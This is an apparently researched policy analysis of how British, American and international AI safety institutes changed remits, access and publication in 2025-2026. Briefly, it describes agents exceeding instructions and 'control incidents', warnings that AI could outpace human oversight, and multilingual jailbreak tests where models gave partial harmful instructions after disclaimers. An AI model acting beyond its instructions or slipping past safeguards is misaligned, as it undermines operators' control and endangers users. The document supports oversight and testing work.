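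*The Telegraph* reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan confirmed the next day that Britain would keep its early access. He partly credited a gathering of AI developers that King Charles had hosted in Scotland. In a speech quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he said the institute was already testing Google's new Gemini 4 Argon.

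*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the institute's time without access at 17 days, the time between the reports in *Politico* and *The Telegraph*. Counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1 gives 40 days.

The institute's mandate did not change when its staff lost access, but they could no longer carry out part of it. Asked how durable the new arrangement was, Narayan told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

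A legal power to demand models would have been of limited help. Parliament could require companies to submit a model before selling it in Britain, but Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so there was no British release to block. If de Zoete's account was right, the EU AI Office did not have the model at launch either, despite having a legal right of access. A British law would be more useful against a company that wanted British customers but preferred not to have its models tested.

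The institute can fall back on models that are free to download, which nobody can stop it from testing. It estimated, however, that these were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, a long lag when capabilities double every four months. It can also test closed models once they are on public sale, but this was not an option for Mythos 5.1.

### Whether the institute is fit for purpose

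Parliament had been asking questions before the dispute began. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained on 7 September that its July request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. In October, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, an article for *The House* magazine, whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew.

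Critics mostly want regulation as well as testing, but they disagree about who should regulate. Labour's manifesto had promised binding rules for the few companies that make the most powerful models. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a supporter of a ban on superintelligence complained that no bill had followed and proposed making the institute the regulator. Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that in November 2026 a Commons committee called for a separate regulator with power to halt dangerous training or block a release. The institute would supply evidence, and ministers would decide how much risk was acceptable.

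Cavanaugh and Camilleri would widen the remit differently, by having the institute help Britain's AI assurance industry. They acknowledge that this would take a deliberate political decision, and warn against overstretching the technical staff or turning the institute into a research funder. Their proposal would make the institute less dependent on early access, whereas a new regulator would mainly give the institute's findings more force.

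The government has responded by promising action while leaving the legal details open. Narayan said in October that ministers would "legislate wherever necessary" and look at how operators could report serious AI incidents. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute said Narayan's plans contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligations for AI developers.

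Burnham went further on 30 November before a committee of senior MPs. He read from a letter in which the institute told him that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, though its staff remained highly uncertain about this. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* quotes the letter's warning that companies were using AI to build their next models, possibly with less and less human involvement. Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI and said he would seek an international agreement on human control.

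Burnham also gave the institute the task of publishing details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and offered its expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The AI Standards Hub had handled official standard-setting in 2024, so the standards work could become a lasting addition to the institute's functions. The arrangement stayed voluntary for companies. Burnham asked them to be transparent and offered them independent evaluations.

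### Which explanations fit

Control by principals explains the British case best. Named ministers announced the main changes on known dates, and the 2025 renaming followed a change of government. Such control also explains the widening of the mandate, since Kyle created the crime team and Burnham asked for the standards work. But the election does not explain why the institute changed in the direction it did. Labour had promised binding regulation, which could have led to an institute with more powers rather than one covering fewer subjects.

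Depoliticisation helps to explain why Kyle ruled out work on bias. He told the Munich conference that the institute's staff were scientists and "not politicians", and that they did not decide what counted as bias or discrimination. He also ruled out freedom of speech, which nobody had asked the institute to study, and this makes most sense as an attempt to keep the institute out of a political argument. The evidence is incomplete, however, because the public criticism came after the decision, and under the theory a disagreement should come first.

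Resource dependence explains the 2026 dispute but not the renaming. The press release that dropped bias also announced a partnership with Anthropic, but a different government unit had negotiated the partnership, and there is no sign that Anthropic wanted bias removed. When the institute launched in 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had welcomed independent evaluations "across the spectrum of risks".

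The multitask problem is plausible but unproven. Cyber results are easy to report, and the founding text made future funding depend on the institute showing that it still needed the money. But the institute has kept up research on alignment and control, where results come more slowly and are harder to count. A breakdown of spending by subject could show whether cyber work is crowding out the rest.

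There is little evidence of goal displacement. The institute's letter to Burnham raised a risk that its staff called highly uncertain, which staff who treated their existing tests as the goal would have had little reason to do. The growth in staff is consistent with bureaucratic expansion, but the new tasks on record came from ministers. The case for bureaucratic expansion would be much stronger with evidence that the institute had proposed the crime team or the standards work before ministers asked for them.

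## The United States' centre: from safety to standards and national security

The American counterpart to Britain's institute has been part of NIST under three names since 2023. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. Its tasks were rewritten in the 2025 change, while the 2026 change affected little more than its name. The center suffered a more serious loss in June 2026. Its staff continued to test AI models, but White House officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its assessments.

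### Three names and two remits

| | AI Safety Institute (2023) | CAISI (June 2025) | CAISSI (autumn 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Safety of advanced AI | Industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research | As for CAISI |
| Functions | Testing, research, guidance, international cooperation | Testing, guidance, voluntary standards, assessing foreign models, opposing foreign regulation | As for CAISI |
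| Risks | Misuse and other dangers of advanced AI | Cyber-attacks, biological and chemical weapons, back doors and covert influence in foreign models | As for CAISI |
| Authority | President Biden's direction | Commerce secretary's announcement, under President Trump's direction | Presidential order on terminology |

No law sets out the centre's duties, so each administration could rewrite them by announcement.

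The institute's main early gain was access to models. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with it in August 2024, and it tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with the British institute, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. The agreements let NIST examine major new models before and after their release, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that they left out some leading developers and did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The government therefore published results by choice and could stop doing so.

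Trump rescinded Biden's main AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The institute survived, although it was missing from the Paris AI summit soon afterwards. In May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that an early draft of the announcement of the new name left the institute's responsibilities largely the same. The version that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced in June dropped "safety" from the name and changed the list of tasks.

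NIST still publishes that list, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre helps write security guidelines and voluntary standards. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and biological or chemical weapons. It compares American systems with those of adversaries, and searches adversaries' systems for back doors and covert influence. It also coordinates testing with defence, energy and intelligence agencies. Abroad, it guards against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and works for US dominance of international standards.

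The new list covered a narrower range of risks but gave the centre more functions. Tracking foreign competition and opposing foreign regulation go well beyond the research, standards and cooperation that Araujo and colleagues described in 2024. Lutnick also promised that "we're not going to regulate it", in a speech quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, although the institute had never had the power to regulate.

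Lutnick gave a political reason for the change, complaining that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed "under the guise of national security", according to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. Yet he kept national security as the criterion for which risks the centre should examine. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the announcement as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. The centre's more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 suggest that he was right about testing.

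The latest name needs much less interpretation. According to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, it follows the presidential order on "super intelligence", which covers official communications and documents other than laws. NIST retitled its general AI page in the same way.

The centre's funding has been small throughout. It receives $10 million a year, the same figure that Araujo and colleagues gave for 2024/25. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million by adding half of a $10 million federal loan spread over two years. Comparisons with Britain therefore vary. Transformer says the British institute has almost six times as much money, while the Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), says about eight times. Both imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million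 a year.

### What NIST encourages and rules out

NIST produces measurements, guidelines and voluntary standards, and much of the centre's work takes one of these forms. In one publication, the centre argues that testers should state the statistical model they use to analyse their results. The centre also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the agency that buys goods and services for the federal government, to help evaluate AI systems during procurement.

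The centre can address a risk through guidance even if its remit does not name that risk. The examples in its list do not include loss of control, but in October 2026 it published ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents might exceed their instructions. It published them with the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The practices include giving agents as few privileges as possible, preparing ways to shut them down and bringing in independent auditors.

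National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the guidance defines a "control incident" as one or more agents taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's rules, controls or security measures. If an attacker tricks an agent with a malicious prompt, the guidance treats the agent's action as instructed. The guidance adapts NIST's older guide to cybersecurity incidents, in which the computer system is the target of an attack, to cases where the AI system is the source of the problem.

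NIST's methods also suit joint projects with industry. In February 2025 the institute agreed to work with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026) that the idea came from the company's early contacts with the institute. Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry.

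The result was DualChem, a set of 600 questions on chemistry that could serve either useful or harmful purposes. Scale tested about 30 advanced models on it. They typically answered half the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67% correctly. They usually answered even questions they identified as potentially dangerous. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. The partners kept the questions private so that developers could not train models on them.

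This arrangement lets a centre with $10 million a year do more than it could afford alone. It also lets a company help design the government's tests, although the government chose the subject in this case.

Being part of NIST limits the centre in other ways. It cannot compel a company to submit a model or delay a release, and under its remit it leads only unclassified evaluations. NIST also belongs to the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is economic growth. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving the centre elsewhere because that purpose could conflict with safety. But a civilian agency has a great advantage over an intelligence agency because it can share its findings with the public and other researchers. The centre partly lost that advantage in 2026.

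### A director, three agreements and an executive order

In April 2026 Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the job of the centre's director shortly after he was chosen. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cites sources who said Burns was still completing his entry formalities when the Commerce Department picked someone else. Other reports said he had already started. Transformer wrote that the White House removed him after four days, and MeriTalk cited a *Washington Post* report that officials acted after realising he had worked for Anthropic.

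The department replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. The reason for the change is less certain. If the *Post* was right, the White House was already making the centre's important decisions in April, bypassing the department that housed it.

In May the centre announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. The announcement then disappeared from the Commerce Department's website without explanation. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that unnamed people told *The Wall Street Journal* that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order on AI. Removing an announcement does not cancel an agreement, so the removal affected what the public knew more than what the centre could test.

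On 2 June, Trump signed the order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He had called off a signing ceremony in May, reportedly after technology executives objected. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) describes the final text as narrower than the earlier one.

The order gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. The whole process is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create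 a licensing system.

The order does not mention the centre. The agencies leading the work must consult the commerce secretary, through NIST's director, about the process as a whole. But NIST is not on the list of bodies that the NSA's director must consult when deciding which models qualify. Since the centre leads only unclassified evaluations, it could not have run the new process without a change to its remit. The order does not change the centre's biological and chemical work or forbid it from running its own cyber tests.

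A shared process might still have strengthened the government's testing. The Congressional Research Service says early access could help agencies find vulnerabilities sooner, but warns that the order leaves the technical roles unclear. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres do the checking and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Even under this proposal, NIST would leave assessing the models to others.

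### Testing without publication

About a week after Trump signed the order, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. The report relied on unnamed sources, and the White House did not confirm it. A spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. Cairncross's office later asked American companies to withhold new models from British testers.

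The halt was not complete, as NIST released an assessment on 17 July of GLM-5.2, one of the open Chinese models that the British institute also tested. *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was probably the most capable open model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of an American model from December 2025. GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models it was compared with.

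The centre published the July assessment and the October guidance, so the Associated Press overstated the change when it wrote in November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". But neither publication covered how safe the newest American models were. Members of Congress began asking in August why public reports on this had stopped.

Testing seems to have continued. Transformer cited two people familiar with the centre who said in July that its staff were still testing advanced models and doing research. Without published results, outsiders have to rely on such accounts and cannot tell whether the centre still covers the same risks.

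The centre can therefore run as many tests as before while fewer people can use the results. Suppose it finds that a new model can break into hospital networks. If it tells only the developer, the developer may fix the problem. If it also tells the NSA, officials can prepare their own systems. People outside the government and the company can use the result only if the centre publishes a careful summary, which would let hospitals take precautions, other researchers check the finding, and voters ask why the model is on sale.

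Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help attackers. That risk would justify removing technical details or delaying a report until the developer has fixed the problem. It is a weaker reason to withhold a short summary of the findings.

The centre also appears to have had little influence on decisions. By July the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the government had delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and that Fall reportedly briefed officials or received briefings on its capabilities, but that these evaluations had little effect. Instead, a handful of senior officials and business leaders, competing for influence over the president, settled the matter. Axios' *Inside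 the White House's AI power center* (2026) likewise describes a group around the White House with influence over AI policy, which includes Susie Wiles, the chief of staff. It also describes a clash between Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

Transformer also notes that in their published safety documents for these models, the companies credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American centre with none. This is weaker evidence because companies choose what to publish and the centre may have reported problems privately.

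Fall resigned in July after about three months. *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (Mitchell, 2026) cites two unnamed sources for the resignation, but a Commerce spokesperson confirmed on the record that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would also serve as the centre's acting director. The centre still had no permanent head in November.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the White House

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the force answers directly to Trump and Wiles. None of the four named leaders comes from NIST or the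 Commerce Department.

The force has a much broader remit than the centre. Trump said it would deal with consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, and help America to keep its lead. The announcement did not give the force the centre's testing work, but it put another body between the centre and the president.

On 8 November the Associated Press said that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Its sources were two former government officials who knew about the discussions and wanted to protect current staff from reprisals. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre. The claim is hard to check because an informal arrangement may leave no public record. If it is true, staff could receive instructions from people not listed as their superiors on the centre's page or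 in any law.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, said that treating model safety as a national security issue pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The US centre's list of risks had already shifted toward national security in 2025, before any closer tie to the White House.

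Others think that closeness to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible, since the centre's problem in the summer was that decision-makers could ignore it. Britain's experience offers some support. Ian Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister when he ran the taskforce, and the British institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. But the British institute kept publishing its findings. The optimists would have a strong case if the American centre gained a permanent director, a larger budget and permission to publish, but in November it had none of these.

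### Why the centre changed

The American case supports the view that principals control an institute's mandate, but here the principals disagreed. Lutnick rewrote the centre's remit in 2025, Congress supplies its money, and the White House reportedly removed a director and stopped the reports. In June 2026, the month of the reported halt, Senator Budd's office published a letter calling for more of the centre's research and sent copies to Wiles, Lutnick and the NSA's director. Congress would need to pass a law or a budget to overrule a White House instruction, which an official can give in an afternoon.

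That balance may change, because Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) records promises of more oversight of AI. A committee that obtained the unpublished assessments could find out which risks the centre still tests for. Congress could also give the centre a legal basis, as several bills propose.

Bureaucratic expansion fits this case in an unusual way, because one agency's growth can shrink another. Some officials told *The Wall Street Journal* that the June order assigned work the centre was already doing to a new group, and that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over evaluations. These officials may have had a stake in the dispute.

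A concern for security would also explain much of this evidence. Officials who feared that reports on American models might help attackers could have stopped those reports and still allowed one on a Chinese model that anyone can download. They might also have preferred the NSA to a centre that leads only unclassified tests. But security does not explain why the announcement of three testing agreements had to be taken down, since it contained nothing that would help attackers misuse a model.

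Resource dependence helps to explain how the centre works, since the centre relies on companies for models and sometimes for tests. It does not explain the halt to publication, because the companies that supplied the models were trying to protect the centre while parts of its own government restricted it. OpenAI asked for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities, possibly because it preferred a civilian tester to security officials who might delay its releases.

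The multitask problem fits poorly so far, because it predicts a shift towards work that is visible to funders, and the halt made testing less visible. If the halt lasts, staff may put more effort into guidance, which they can still publish. The October practices look like an early sign of this, but they may instead stem from a request in the AI Action Plan for NIST to work on AI incidents, made in July 2025, long before the halt.

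NIST's technical reputation did not keep the centre out of politics, although the idea of depoliticisation suggests it might have. By most accounts, Burns lost his post because of a former employer. The centre also shows little sign of goal displacement. Staff based the October practices on an old NIST method, as the theory predicts for a young body inside an older agency, but they adapted it to a new kind of incident.

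## The international network of institutes: from safety to measurement

Nine countries and the European Union belong to the network of national AI institutes. They launched it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. By then, Britain and the United States had dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes. The network's stated aims narrowed with the new name, but its joint tests had focused on measurement methods from the start.

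### Three statements of purpose

No treaty set up the network, and its remit comes from short public statements. The first was the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), from the Seoul summit in May 2024. Germany and Italy signed it but did not join the network, whose last place went to Kenya, a non-signatory, that September. CSIS lists the statement's possible activities as coordinating research, sharing resources and information, developing best practices, and exchanging or jointly developing evaluations.

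In San Francisco that November, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) adopted a mission statement with four priorities: research, testing, guidance and inclusion. Inclusion meant helping countries at every level of development take part in the science of AI safety. The third text, the UK government's press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, announced the new name after a meeting in San Diego and said that Britain would become the network's coordinator.

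| Function | Seoul, May 2024 | San Francisco, November 2024 | Renaming, December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Exchange or joint development of evaluations | Joint tests and shared results, "as appropriate" | The network's main purpose | Kept |
| Best practice | Included | For running tests and interpreting them | For measurement and evaluation | Kept, without interpretation |
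| Exchange of information | Included | Research results and technical tools | Included | Kept |
| Research | Coordinated research on AI safety | Research on risks and capabilities | Science of measuring capabilities | Narrowed |
| Reducing risk | Common understanding of AI safety | Solutions that would minimise harm | No mention | No longer mentioned |
| Standards | International standards | No mention | No mention | No longer mentioned after Seoul |
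| Inclusion | Equitable development as a general aim | One of four priorities | No mention | No longer mentioned |

The Seoul entry on standards comes from a summary by Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology policy. The UK government also said at the time that countries would align their work on standards. In its San Francisco statement, the network promised only "interoperable principles and best practices", so it had dropped standards from its stated aims a year before it was renamed, while Joe Biden was still president.

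References to risk disappeared later and more abruptly. The San Francisco statement mentions risks seven times, and the December press release does not mention them at all. It presents the network as a way to build public trust, and so to encourage adoption, innovation and new jobs. However, a press release from one member is weaker evidence than a mission statement from all ten, and it does not formally give up any of the network's functions.

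The network does seem to have dropped one subject, AI-generated content. When it launched, it announced more than $11 million for research on such content, according to NIST. In July 2025 Australia and Canada led the publication of a research agenda on managing the risks. The network did not mention the subject in its announcements of December 2025, February 2026 and July 2026.

### What the joint tests measured

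The network has published three joint tests, all from before the renaming:

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Singapore, Britain |
| Other participants | Unnamed members, who gave "input" | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea, United States | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea |
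| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Unnamed models, both open and closed |
| Languages | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading comprehension, multilingual questions | Harmful requests, cyber tasks | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information, cyber tasks |

The first joint test was a trial run to help the institutes learn how to test models together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) acknowledged that two of its three benchmarks, or standard sets of questions, were probably too easy to tell strong models apart. Three institutes gave the same model the same mathematics questions and got scores of 89.9%, 94.8% and 96.4%. After comparing their code and records, they traced the differences to how their software read the answers and how much text the model could write. Singapore then corrected its score from 89.9% to 96.2%.

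The reading test produced a wider gap, with scores of 73.3 in Britain, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the United States. The American team wrote more detailed instructions and had the model reason step by step. If all three governments had required a score of 80, the model would have passed only in the United States.

The second exercise asked whether a model's safeguards work equally well in different languages. Members produced 6,000 translated prompts, and a language model judged whether the responses were safe. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) reports that these automatic scores looked similar across most languages until human reviewers checked them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judge and the reviewers disagreed more than 5% of the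 time in six of the ten languages, and 18.9% of the time in Japanese. In Kiswahili, models sometimes added a disclaimer and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway.

The third exercise tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. The part on fraud and leaks used about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools. The agents behaved safely in about 40% of the English tasks, and in 60–70% for the best combinations of model and risk, compared with about 99% in the earlier test of conversations. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* says this comparison is only suggestive, because the dataset was small and the models differed. The two AI judges disagreed with human reviewers 23% and 28% of the time, and were more lenient in most languages.

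In the cyber part, technical faults in the test environment affected 13% to 40% of the tasks the agents failed. The agents could still have solved these tasks another way, but the faults may have made the models look less capable than they were. A government that relied on such a test without reading the transcripts could underestimate a threat.

These findings about testing are useful, but they provide little evidence about whether any model is safe. The report on the second exercise warns readers not to use its results to judge whether a system is fit for release. No joint test is known to have covered an unreleased model. In the joint tests, the network's working mandate was therefore measurement well before members changed the name.

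Since July 2025 even this work seems to have stopped. Adan and colleagues looked for further joint tests up to October 2026 and found none.

### Whether the United States withdrew

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* claims that the network "has frayed as the United States withdrew from joint testing commitments". The network's records support part of this. American staff led the first exercise, contributed only input and analysis on cyber tasks to the second, and took no part in the third. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, does not even list the United States as a participant in the second exercise.

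But the records do not show a withdrawal from a commitment. Under the mission statement, members' work on testing "may include" joint exercises, so members are not obliged to take part. The United States also remained an active member. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists it as attending the network's meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, the month of the third exercise. Kenya contributed to that exercise but is not on the attendance list, so attendance at meetings does not reliably show who does the testing.

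In December 2025 the American centre, then called CAISI, hosted the San Diego meeting. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that the meeting's conclusions reflected many of CAISI's own efforts, including its draft guidance on automated tests. NIST also said that the centre wanted the network's technical practices to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The United States had stopped joining the tests but was therefore still helping to decide how others should run theirs. There has been no further test, so it is not known whether the United States would join one.

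### From shared principles to guidance

In February 2026, shortly before a summit in India, members published eight points of agreement and five open questions in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should state their objectives in advance, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, check transcripts for faults, and report how uncertain the results are. Most of this is ordinary good scientific practice, but it still has some value for AI, as the pilot had shown how easily three expert teams could get different scores.

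The members did not settle whether evaluations should use risk models, meaning explicit theories of how the thing being measured could lead to harm in the real world, even though they had issued a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI fifteen months earlier, in November 2024. There is a reasonable case for leaving this open, because some tests, such as public benchmarks, are not meant to measure risk.

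*Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), the network's first guidance document, followed in July. It covers automatically scored tests and is for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for governments and businesses. Evaluators following it first decide why they are testing and define exactly what they want to measure. They then choose an existing benchmark, checking that it is hard enough and that the model is unlikely to have seen the questions in training.

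The next step is capability elicitation, which means finding the prompts and settings that bring out what a model can do. The American team's higher score on the pilot's reading test shows why this matters. Finally, evaluators run the test, keep records and look for faults. Under the guidance, they should also compare automatic scores with human judgements on a sample of answers, a lesson from the second and third exercises.

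The guidance leaves out many of the tests that matter most for safety:

- red-teaming, in which testers try to break a model's safeguards
- tests of AI agents
- tests of propensity, meaning how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as deceiving its user
- studies of how much a model helps a person to do something harmful or useful
- assessments that need specialist knowledge to judge a model's answers

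It also leaves out how to interpret results, even though the interpretation of tests was the only example of shared guidance in the San Francisco mission statement. The network says it may cover some of these areas later, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) gives particular priority to agents.

Members chose automated tests partly because new evaluators are likely to start with them. But the guidance warns that automation can push evaluators to measure what a machine can easily score rather than what they want to know. This is similar to the multitask problem, except that the pressure comes from the ease of automated scoring, whether or not a funder is monitoring the evaluators.

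Members have gone further on their own in some areas. Singapore's institute published advice on testing whole AI systems, including the software around a model. France's institute recommended starting with light tests and asking which results would change a decision. Canada's institute argued for openness about methods while keeping sensitive details, such as test questions on biological weapons, private (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *What information should AI evaluators share?*).

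The guidance is voluntary. If evaluators follow it, a bank that hires two firms to test the same model should get results it can compare, and governments might be able to use one another's tests instead of repeating them. But governments cannot use the guidance to decide which scores are too dangerous, and it does not give institutes access to models that developers want to keep private.

It could matter more in the European Union. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, as the guidance points out. A developer could use the network's methods to show that it meets this requirement, which would give some of the network's technical advice indirect legal weight.

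### Members with different remits

The members share an interest in evaluation, but their domestic tasks and resources are very different. The last column below shows how many of the three joint tests each member had a documented role in, as counted by Adan and colleagues.

| Member | Remit or resources at home | Exercises in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Evaluation methods, research into possible standards, international coordination | 1 of 2 |
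| Singapore | Testing, safer model design, and tracing how and where AI content was made | 3 of 3 |
| South Korea | A safety institute, announced in May 2024 | 1 of 2 |
| Canada | A safety institute, with C$50 million over five years | 0 of 2 |
| Australia | Monitoring, testing, and sharing information on capabilities, risks and harms | 2 of 2 |
| Kenya | A lasting evaluation team and mandate, but no documented computing power of its own | 0 of 2 |
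| EU AI Office | Enforcement of the AI Act for general-purpose models, codes of practice, evaluation | 1 of 2 |

The EU AI Office differs most from the other members of the network because it can penalise developers. It also has to promote innovation and the adoption of AI. The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* argues that the office is not really a safety institute, because the European Commission designed it to enforce the AI Act and later gave it the institute role. The centre doubted that companies would trust a regulator as they trust an institute, and noted that the office's safety unit still had no head more than 100 days after the office launched in 2024.

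The second doubt has weakened since then. By July 2025 the office was one of only three members to run the cyber tests on agents, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). Its two roles could still cause trouble inside the network, because other institutes may hesitate to share what a company told them in confidence with a body that can fine the company.

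Such differences limit what the network can agree on. Suppose members wanted to set a level of cyber capability above which developers should delay a release. The EU AI Office might be able to use the agreement in enforcement. Most other members could only ask companies to comply, and the American centre, whose remit includes opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation, might object to any such threshold. All members can agree on testing methods, such as how many times to repeat a test.

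An institute's influence depends on its resources as well as its remit. Adan and colleagues distinguish authority over a test's design from control of the computers, models and funding it needs. Kenya's part in the design grew from checking and analysing Kiswahili answers in the second exercise to writing ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation in the third. But Singapore ran the tasks on its own platform and used its own scoring method. The automatic judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the people best placed to notice their errors had little control over the scoring.

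The researchers recommend giving each participant direct access to the models and the lead on at least one part of an exercise. This would do more for the inclusion promised in 2024 than extra translation work. It would also cost more and make tests harder to keep consistent, which was the main lesson of the pilot. Poverty is not the only reason for the division of labour, since Canada, like Kenya, ran no models. The records do not show whether either country wanted to.

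Kenya's case also shows how loosely members use the word "institute". Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) found in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* that no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute, while Adan and colleagues refer to Kenya's institute by name. Adan and Wiaterek worked on both papers, so the difference probably comes from different definitions of an institute, or from a change during the year between the papers.

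These members show little sign of having narrowed as Britain and the United States did. Japan's institute concentrated on evaluation methods and possible standards from the start. Australia joined the network before it had an institute, and the one it has since created covers risks and harms as well as capabilities, according to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*. The EU AI Office widened when it took on safety work. The Singaporean, Canadian and Australian institutes still had "safety" in their names in July 2026. Without spending figures, a gradual change in what they work on would be hard to spot, but no government is known to have ordered one.

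### A retreat or a better focus

The renaming could have been a concession to keep every member in the network, which is the natural reading of a headline such as MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The United States had rewritten its own centre's remit six months before the renaming and missed the third joint test a month after that rewrite. It then hosted the meeting that confirmed the new name. If the United States had left, the network would have lost the country where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based.

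No public document shows that American officials asked for the change, though. Britain, which became coordinator, had dropped the word "safety" before the United States did and may have wanted the change just as much. The British press release instead attributes the new name to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

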